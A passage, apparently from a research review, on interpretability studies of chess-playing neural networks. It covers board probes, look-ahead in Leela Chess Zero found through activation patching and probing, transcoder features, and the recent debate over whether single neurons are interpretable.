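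Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have "no causal role" in most of their models. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because all their probes read the last layer. Karvonen also found that editing the last layer had almost no effect, while editing the fifth of eight layers usually worked. Middle layers could use the board to calculate legal moves, and a copy of the board could remain in the activations without affecting any later computation. Making that copy more accurate would not improve the moves.

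Balogh and Jelasity also used different labels, marking pieces as white or black regardless of whose turn it was. This choice hardly matters for Karvonen's probes, because a probe used only on White's turns can treat "mine" and "white" as the same thing. A single linear probe used on both players' turns cannot. In the model trained on human games without a joint probe, Balogh and Jelasity's probe classified 97.0% of squares correctly. This is nearly two errors per board, compared with about one error every four boards for Karvonen's best probe. Some of the errors that Balogh and Jelasity's adversary exploited may therefore have been in the probe rather than in the model's own representation of the board.

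The test inputs explain more of the disagreement than the training data does. Training data can't be the main reason, because their human games came from the same collection that Karvonen used. Karvonen measured the average effect of an edit in ordinary positions, while the adversary searched for the worst case. A model can use its board representation in most positions and still misapply a rule in a few. The most common errors under attack included moving a piece that was blocked or that could not answer a check, which a person who sees every piece correctly can also do.

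Editing activations during an attack would tell us more about why these models make illegal moves. Researchers could take the games that end in an illegal move, decode the board at a middle layer and correct any wrong squares in the activations. If the move then became legal, a faulty board had caused the failure. If the decoded board was already right, the failure more likely came from how later layers apply the rules. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit activations, so Karvonen's intervention remains the most direct evidence on whether these models use the board.

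### Recovering exact positions

The probes show that next-move prediction can produce a very accurate representation of the board, but one misplaced piece can make a move illegal. Walker and Lyons (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chess-World-Model*. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right. The networks received the correct positions during training, so the benchmark tests whether an architecture can learn to track the game, not whether it would learn to do so from predicting moves alone.

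The largest networks, with about 40 million weights, recovered between 99.95% and 99.99% of positions in new human games. On random games cut to the same lengths, they recovered between 96.6% and 99.0%. On full-length random games, one of them fell to 61%. Some of that last drop may come from move numbers higher than those common in training, since a wrong move number is enough to make a position count as wrong. The drop on the shortened random games is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that the networks partly rely on patterns of human play, as the adversarial results also indicate.

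General-purpose language models have a different task, which is to write out the position when asked. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the moves of human games and asked for the resulting board. To score the answer, they generated random sequences of four legal moves from the model's board and checked whether the same moves were legal on the real one. A board that is correct except for a missing king has more than 98% of its squares right, but it would do badly on this test.

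The average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. If each of the four moves was equally likely to be legal, the chance per move fell from 88% to 35%. Yet Harang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's chance of producing a legal next move stayed close to 100%. As in the earlier tests with starting squares, a model can find a legal move without getting the whole position right. Errors in a written board are also weak evidence about the activations, which may encode more of the position than the model can write in the required format.

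Later models do much better. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes tasks in which a model receives a position and up to 15 moves and must write the exact resulting position. GPT-5 answered 97% of questions correctly in the category that contains these tasks and others, such as listing legal moves, but it still sometimes invented pieces or misplaced a knight. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) presents whole games that the Fugu system played without seeing a board, though these are selected examples, not a measured success rate.

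High scores on such tests do not show that a model keeps the board in its activations. GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it could update the position in text, one move at a time. Karvonen's models could not do this and had to reconstruct the board within a fixed number of layers, which makes their activations a better place to look for an internal board.

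## Leela Chess Zero: representations of future moves

The board representations that researchers found in Othello-GPT and in Karvonen's chess models represent the current position, which the moves so far determine. A future move also depends on choices that the players haven't made yet. Strong players often choose a move because of what will follow it, and a network might do the same. Probes for mate threats gave a first hint of this in AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in Leela Chess Zero (Leela).

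People who say that a network "plans" may mean that it represents future moves, looks ahead or searches. A network represents a future move if its activations carry information about that move. It looks ahead if it also uses this information to choose its current move. It searches if it works through several lines of play, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the move with the best outcome. A network could represent a future move without using it to choose the current one, or look ahead along one promising line without comparing that line with others.

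### The network and the puzzles

As in the AlphaZero study, Jenner and colleagues examined the policy network without the search program, so it had to choose a move in a single pass through its layers. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network in the study was trained to imitate searches that used an earlier version of Leela, so training rewarded it for finding in one pass what a search would find.

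The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own 768 activations, and attention heads carry information between squares. The probability of a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might similarly store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

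Many good moves don't require look-ahead, so the choice of positions matters. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

The researchers dropped any puzzle in which a much weaker network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave one of these moves less than 50%, because when Leela fails, it may be representing one of many wrong lines, and they would not know which to look for. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, since otherwise nobody could predict the third move. These filters left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

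In the paper's main example, White checks the king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

### Patching the square of a future move

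To get a second input for activation patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They kept the alterations that reduced the probability Leela gave the right move to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's output. This criterion favours subtle changes that a simple rule would miss. In the example, the alteration is on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king.

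The researchers then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered version, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move. For a probability *p*,

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and a probability of 90% has log odds of about 2.2. The same drop in log odds changes a probability near 50% more than one near 100%, as the table shows.

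| Probability before patching | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.5 | After a drop of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

In the example, patching h6 has the greatest effect in the early layers, patching h4 in the middle layers and patching g6 in the late layers. The effects averaged over all the puzzles follow the same order. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average.

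For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. The average drop for these squares was only 0.55. This comparison is demanding because they chose the worst of about 61 squares separately for each puzzle, while the third move's target was fixed in advance.

The effects on h6 and g6 were predictable, because the two inputs differ only on h6, and g6 is the first move's target square, which feeds directly into that move's probability. But nothing in the architecture gives h4 a special role in a knight move to g6. The best explanation is that the network stores information on h4 that is relevant to the coming rook move, and that this information affects its choice of the knight move.

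The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

### Carrying information between squares

The effect of patching shifts from h4 to g6 late in the network, so something must carry information between the two squares. The main candidate is L12H12, an attention head in layer 12. Patching its output had a much larger average effect than patching any other head's.

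An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each of which controls how much information one square receives from another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this one entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

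Still, removing the entry had a smaller effect in most puzzles, so this head can be only part of the explanation. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the interventions had essentially no effect on some puzzles. The team could explain many of these cases individually, but he acknowledged that these explanations might not convince readers.

Other heads seem to help compute what a future move would achieve. Among the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow the bishop's moves and 29 that follow the rook's. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at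 least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

These heads probably also do simpler things, such as finding which pieces attack which squares in the current position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which splits a network into interpretable features, describes some that pass information about a bishop to the squares it controls.

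### Decoding the third move

The interventions show that a particular square matters, but not that its activations specify a move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the first move's target square *t*₁ as given and scores every square *y* as a possible target for the third move:

$$s_y = (U\mathbf{h}_y)\cdot(V\mathbf{h}_{t_1}), \qquad \Pr(t_3=y)=\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_z e^{s_z}}$$

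Here **h** stands for a square's activations, and *U* and *V* are weight matrices that the probe learns. Each matrix reduces 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the probe compares the results for the two squares. A second probe of the same form predicts where the moving piece starts.

On puzzles not used in training, the probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. Random guessing among the 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even the untrained network's activations help somewhat, presumably because the arrangement of the pieces makes some squares more likely than others.

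The gap between 92% and 15% shows that the third move is far easier to decode from the trained network than from the untrained one. However, an untrained network is a lenient baseline, because a trained network should also represent attacks, pins and exposed kings in the present position, and the probe itself might compute a likely third move from these. Probing the weak network would be a stricter test, because that network has learned some chess but doesn't find the solvers' moves in these puzzles.

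Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The interventions make the case much stronger, although they target squares rather than the directions the probe found. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but random changes of similar size did as much harm. The team also had no result showing that adding a direction made Leela prepare for a different future move. Karvonen's edits, by contrast, predictably changed which moves were legal. The evidence is therefore less direct for Leela's future moves than for the boards in the models trained on game records.

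### Sacrifices and rejected solutions

In 83% of the puzzles that passed the filters, the opponent's reply landed on the square the solver had just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This usually means that the solver sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it. Sacrifices are hard for the weak network to find, so the filters kept a disproportionate share of them.

The effects were generally stronger in these puzzles than in the other 17%. For L12H12, the result reversed when the first two moves had different target squares, and removing the one entry had less effect than removing the other 4,095. The evidence that this head carries information from a future move to the present one therefore applies mainly to puzzles in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

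The filters also excluded puzzles that Leela failed, so the study could not show whether look-ahead always leads to the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a group of these failures. As Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, they applied the network's output step to the activations of earlier layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

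A middle layer can give the right move a high probability even when the network hasn't worked out the moves that follow. In one example from Sandmann and colleagues, a winning queen sacrifice had a probability of 63% after the first layer, which is probably too early for the network to have worked out a line of play. They therefore repeated the three earlier tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, chosen with similar filters. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and removing the same entry of L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

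Something else must therefore have outweighed the right move. In 87% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Late layers also tended to favour moves that kept the player's own king safe. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

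This supports their view that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. But puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a push toward riskier moves should help even if the network has not found the answer, and this may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network given the same push solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The difference suggests that many solutions were already partly available, but the second figure shows that the push does more than recover them.

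Look-ahead is thus only one influence on Leela's move. Even if a researcher finds the future rook move in the activations, Leela may not play the knight sacrifice. Bad training targets don't explain the failures either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these positions, an average of 93% of the search effort went to the right move.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

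*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the experiments to lines of five and seven moves. The seventh move is the solver's fourth, counting the one it is about to play. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and probes for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained copy. Cruz concludes that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and places the seventh move near the network's limit. The evidence for the seventh move is weak.

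The results depended heavily on how the squares in a line were related. Cruz labelled puzzles by their moves' target squares, giving each new square the next number. A puzzle is labelled 112 if the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the solver then plays elsewhere, and 123 if all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 was important for 112 puzzles and much less so for the rest. In longer lines, it also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's, especially when the moves just before followed the same pattern of capture and new square.

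One head serves both the third and the fifth move, which is some evidence that the network learned a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each combination. But the head's behaviour in one group of five-move puzzles contradicts the proposed rule, and another head, L12H17, seems to do similar work in positions that don't lead to checkmate.

Probes could also predict the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the target squares of those replies had no substantial direct effect when they differed from the target squares of the solver's moves. The network may use this information in a way that patching does not detect, or it may not need it.

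Search requires considering more than one line of play, so Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela had two leading candidates for the first move, each followed by a predictable reply and a predictable third move. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these conditions. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Leela therefore seems to represent future moves on two lines at once, and those on each line seem to affect the choice between them.

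Cruz describes this as considering alternative sequences, but it doesn't show that the network searches. Move probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one move strengthens the others. If two moves each have a probability of 50% and patching lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73%. This would happen even if the network assessed each line separately and never compared the positions they lead to. Some might still call that a simple form of search, since the final probabilities compare the lines, but nobody has shown that Leela goes through the intermediate positions one by one.

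Jenner told Filan about an unpublished experiment on a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. When the team intervened on one of these moves, the network still predicted a win. When they intervened on both, its predicted chance of winning fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. This is the result to expect if the network represented that either mate was enough to win. The team had no easy way to find many such positions, so the result remains anecdotal.

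### Recognising patterns or calculating

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a forum post from September 2024, argues that all of Jenner and colleagues' results are consistent with pattern recognition. A network could learn patterns that span several moves without learning any general procedure for working out what happens next.

The post's author had already applied this argument to the example puzzle in a discussion of Jenner and colleagues' work. A network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn the exceptions one at a time, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. The network's choice of move would also depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would change that choice, as it did in Leela.

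This is a strong objection to calling the mechanism "calculation", but not to the narrower claim that the network looks ahead. If the stored pattern includes information about a specific rook move to h4, and the network uses it to choose the knight move, then the network looks ahead in Jenner and colleagues' sense. It is still unclear whether the information comes from a general procedure or from a collection of patterns. As with Othello-GPT's local rules, testing the network on combinations of pieces missing from the training games should show the difference.

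Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might recognise the knight sacrifice only on these exact squares, or also in mirror image, or in any position where the pawn that should guard g6 cannot safely capture. These patterns are increasingly general, and at some point they start to resemble an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela in the middle of this range, partly because the same attention heads are active in many positions.

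The forum post also reports a test of whether the network generalises to composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary game positions. Its author collected 193,704 problems from a German chess problem society and kept the 1,895 that had standard rules and exactly one winning move. Leela found the first move in just over half of them.

The author then checked whether Leela's results resembled those of a player who calculates. Such a player should find longer mates harder, but Leela solved them more often than short ones. A player who has seen a forced mate should also be confident of winning, but Leela's average estimated chance of winning was only about 40% in the problems it solved, however long the mate, and about 30% in those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

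The confidence results are more informative, because composers usually make the first move of a short mate surprising, so length tracks difficulty less closely in these problems than in ordinary games. The author offers a similar explanation. Another network also shows no clear ordering by length. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen rating. As the rating rose, later attention heads became more important, but the extra shift for puzzle solutions did not clearly differ between mates in one, two and three. This is weak evidence about Leela, since Maia-3 learned to copy people, including their mistakes.

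Jenner replied that the problems in the experiment were too hard. Leela may often have picked the right first move because it looked natural, without representing why it won, in which case we would expect a low forecast of a win. Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network to remove puzzles where this was likely. In the puzzles they kept, patching the third move's target square also lowered Leela's forecast of a win, so for those puzzles the forecast does depend on information about the future move.

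The mismatch between move and forecast also occurs outside composed problems. In the queen sacrifice that Sandmann and colleagues describe, Leela gave the winning move a final probability of 36%, almost tied for first, but estimated its chance of winning at 8%. After the sacrifice, the forecast rose to 99%. A search would have used the later evaluation to revise the earlier one. This is a single example from a set of failures, so it cannot show how often Leela's forecasts miss a win that its move probabilities partly reflect.

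The two sides disagree less than the forum post's title suggests. Its author accepts that Leela may combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but considers calculation ruled out as a substantial source of the network's strength. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a little, but objects to "ruled out" because the problems were so specialised. Cruz also could not determine whether the results reflect planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

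Controlling the training data would test this more directly. The forum author proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one tactical pattern removed only from the mate examples. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the final position should still recognise the mate, while one that relies on stored patterns should miss it. Jenner expected that even a network without a general search procedure would pass if the missing pattern was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as every mate along the back row. The experiment would therefore have to remove patterns of different breadths to find where the network begins to fail.

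## Leela Chess Zero: splitting the network into interpretable features

Jenner and colleagues knew what to look for in Leela, such as a rook move to h4, and could test whether the activations for that square mattered. Probes also depend on knowing what to look for, because they find only properties that somebody has thought to label. Researchers can instead split a network's activations into parts without using labels, and then work out what each part represents. McGrath and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero but could not explain most of the patterns in its later blocks. Sparse decomposition, a newer method, has gone further with Leela.

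### Three features in two dimensions

The simplest way to split up a layer is to study one activation at a time. This works badly if the network stores more features than it has activations, which is called superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think there is ample evidence of superposition in neural networks.

Suppose that two activations have to record three properties of a square: whether it holds a pinned piece (A), whether an enemy pawn attacks it (B) and whether a knight could fork two pieces from it (C). Only two directions at right angles fit into two dimensions, but three directions fit at 120 degrees to each other:

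$$\mathbf{d}_A=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{d}_B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \mathbf{d}_C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The activations are the sum of the directions for the properties that are present. A later layer can read off one property by taking a weighted sum of the activations, using the numbers in that property's direction as weights.

| Properties present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
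|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one property is present, a layer that replaces negative results with zero gets exactly the right answer. If two are present, both come out at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore suits properties that rarely occur together. It also makes single activations misleading. The first activation responds to all three properties, since it is 1 for a pinned piece and −0.5 for either of the others.

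A transcoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a small model that imitates one of the network's blocks of neurons while using only a few features at a time. If **x** is the input to the block, the transcoder computes

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{Top-}K(W_E\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_E),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_D\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

The first equation computes a score for every feature and sets all but the *K* largest scores to zero. The second multiplies each remaining score by that feature's output vector and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until **ŷ** is close to the block's actual output. In the example, the rows of *W*<sub>E</sub> would be the three directions. A square with only a pinned piece gets the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and with *K* = 1 only the first is kept. The transcoder then outputs what the block adds in response to a pinned piece.

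### From features to written chess rules

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies this method to BT4, a larger Leela network than the one Jenner and colleagues studied, with 1,024 activations for each square. Transcoders cover only the blocks of neurons, so the researchers also split up the attention heads. Each attention feature gives square *i* a single number, collected from all the squares *j*:

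$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

Here *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention from square *i* to square *j*, and **w** selects the information at square *j* that the feature uses. The terms of the sum show where the information came from. For example, they can show that a feature on h7 is active because of a bishop on d3.

Every layer has 16,384 features of each kind, and at most 30 of each kind can be active on a square at once. The features account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of every block they replace, but a substantial share is unaccounted for in some blocks, especially the attention blocks in the middle layers.

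To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule, and had a program check the rule on other positions. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares on which the rule holds. Recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. The layers in this table are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Layer | Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
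|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds an enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | holds an enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 14 | is where Leela's top move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| 14 | is where Leela's top move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| 7 | has the same colour as the player's own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| 1 | is where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

A feature with high precision and low recall is active almost only where the rule holds, but on few of the squares where it does. For example, in 10,000 positions, the feature for the start of Leela's move would be active on about 170 of the 10,000 starting squares and on about 23 other squares. Its activity is a good sign that a move starts there, but the network must mark the other 98% of starting squares in some other way. The study attributes this to the network drawing finer distinctions than the rule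 does, with separate features for different kinds of moves.

Low recall can also mean that the rule doesn't describe what the feature detects. The rule "same colour as the king's square" holds for half of all squares, so a feature that was active at random would already reach a precision of 50%. A feature that marked the squares attacked by a bishop on that colour would reach 100%, because a bishop never changes colour. Its recall would be low, because the bishop attacks only some of those squares, and the rule would not mention the bishop.

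Some feature names are also more specific than the rules used to test them. One feature in layer 13 is labelled "checkmate target" for the player's queen or rook, but its rule requires only a check, and only 64.5% of the feature's active squares satisfy that rule. The 21 tested features were selected from about 490,000, so they show that readable features exist but not how common they are.

In a broader, blind comparison, three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored how consistent each unit's active squares were, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. The attention features might have scored higher if the raters had also seen which squares the information came from. A high score means that the raters saw a pattern, whether or not Leela uses it.

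### Linking features by intervention

The researchers tested for use by removing features while Leela itself was running. If a feature has activation *a* and output vector **w**, the intervention changes the network's activations **h** to

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,a\,\mathbf{w}$$

Setting α = −1 subtracts exactly what the feature contributed, and the resulting change in a move's probability measures the feature's effect on that move. For each move, the researchers selected the most influential features, then removed them one at a time and measured how the later ones changed. They drew an arrow wherever the change was large enough. The resulting diagram, called a "reasoning pathway", shows how features in early layers affect later ones and finally the move.

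Gaps in the reconstruction don't invalidate the measured effects, because the interventions act on the original network. But because of these gaps, a pathway can leave out steps that no feature captured.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4, the pathway contains a group of rook-attack features on h4. Attention features in the last layer carry their influence to g6. Jenner and colleagues had traced much of this transfer to one attention head, and the pathway also shows what kind of information moves between the squares.

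The pathways for Leela's two leading moves have little in common. The researchers took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either set. The average was 7%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100, and it was 14% for pairs of moves starting from the same square. They describe this as parallel reasoning. Some of the separation must come from the architecture, because a move's probability depends only on the final activations of its two squares. We would also expect separate pathways if Leela assessed each move without comparing the positions that follow, so this result isn't evidence of search.

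### The missed mate in one

Among Lichess puzzles, BT4 finds the right move in 99.6% of mates in one and 70.7% of mates in five. The study's main case is a mate in one that the network misses, which is rare. White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7, next to the black king, with protection from a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 blocks its path. The network gives the mate a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for capturing on d7 with the queen.

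The mate depends on the bishop, and three attention features in different layers carry information from d3 to h7. When the researchers blocked that connection in all three, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they subtracted twice the features' output, it fell to 0.7%. They attribute the difference to similar features in several layers, which can compensate for each other. That is plausible, since the three output vectors are nearly parallel. But subtracting twice the output reverses the features' contribution rather than just removing it, possibly putting the activations in a state that never occurs in play, so the drop to 23.4% is the better measure of what these features contribute.

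One feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there. If it did, capturing on h7 would lose the queen for a pawn, and the probability of that move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 also became inactive. As with the edited boards in Othello-GPT, the edit had the effect that the functional description predicts.

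White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, strongly affects Leela's preference for the pawn capture. The researchers tested this in two ways, by taking the pawn off the board and by removing only the feature that marks it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn off the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
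| queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The close match is strong evidence that the feature represents the pawn for the rest of the network. The study's explanation for the change is less well supported. It proposes that the pawn makes Leela's position look safe by protecting the queen on h3, which leads the network to overvalue cautious moves. Removing the pawn feature did weaken a later feature that tends to be more active when a queen facing exchange is protected. But when the researchers suppressed that later feature directly, the mate gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 from removing the pawn feature. Suppressing it also made the queen capture on d7 more likely, whereas removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated that move. Most of the pawn's effect must therefore depend on something other than this later feature.

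The method shows which facts about the board affect the choice of move, including one that a chess player would not have thought to test. It also identifies some of the steps correctly, but it doesn't yet explain the mistake.

### Features in a network that imitates people

Leela learned from games between engines, while Maia-3 learned to predict human moves. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on two neighbouring layers of an earlier version of Maia-3 and obtained 8,192 features. Many correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. Others made sense only when the researchers looked at which square was active instead of the position as a whole.

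Monroe and colleagues show the first 20 features from each of two layers. The features are in arbitrary order, so this is a fairer sample than a list of the best examples. However, they chose the two layers because these seemed the most interpretable. They named the features from the positions that activated them most strongly and did no rule checks or interventions. They call the results preliminary.

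Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can change the skill level without changing a single weight. Litman did this in September 2026, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and removing each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn. The average change that removing the heads of layer *l* makes to a move's score is that layer's mass *m*<sub>l</sub>, and the centre of mass is

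$$\text{centre}=\frac{\sum_l l\,m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

For example, if layer 2 has a mass of 0.6 and layer 6 has a mass of 0.2, the centre is at layer 3. If the mass of layer 6 rises to 0.6, the centre moves to layer 4, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Something similar happens in Maia-3. For forks of the king and queen, the centre moved deeper at every step, by a total of 0.5 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks and 0.9 for knight forks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, but two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at the top rating as at the bottom, and came to account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. One of these later heads attends between squares a knight's move apart, often linking a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it.

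The higher probabilities the network gives to good moves don't explain the shift, because the centre of mass for blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper as the rating rose, even though blunders became less probable. So which part of the network detects the fork depends on the rating entered. A functional description of Maia-3 has to specify that rating, just as a description of a network trained on two versions of Othello has to specify the rules.

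Litman also moved the enemy king or queen out of the fork. The shift in depth was 0.40 layers for the knight's check alone, 0.34 for its attack on the queen alone, and 0.86 for the fork. This may mean that the network treats a fork as more than the sum of two attacks. But shifts in depth need not add up even if the network treats a fork as just two attacks. Litman suggests using transcoders to check whether the network has a separate fork feature.

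### The case for single neurons

All of this work assumes that a network's neurons are the wrong place to look for interpretable features. In late 2026 several researchers challenged that assumption, mostly with evidence from language models. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations that the next layers receive.

Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that tracing a language model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders, but they reconstruct their input activations instead of predicting a block's output.

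Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. The essay argues that the best-known examples of superposition in image networks were misread. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90% of these units have one main function.

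On this view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed from a single idea. One neuron responded first to the letter pair "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Its strongest inputs would look arbitrary to anyone who hadn't followed its training.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, tested a newer Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then studied individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

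Distinguishing texts that activate a neuron from random ones is an easy test. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description as loose as "American places" might pass. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible predictions of this kind could have. This is closer to what a functional description should achieve, although it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

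In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples for detecting harmful text.

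### Objections

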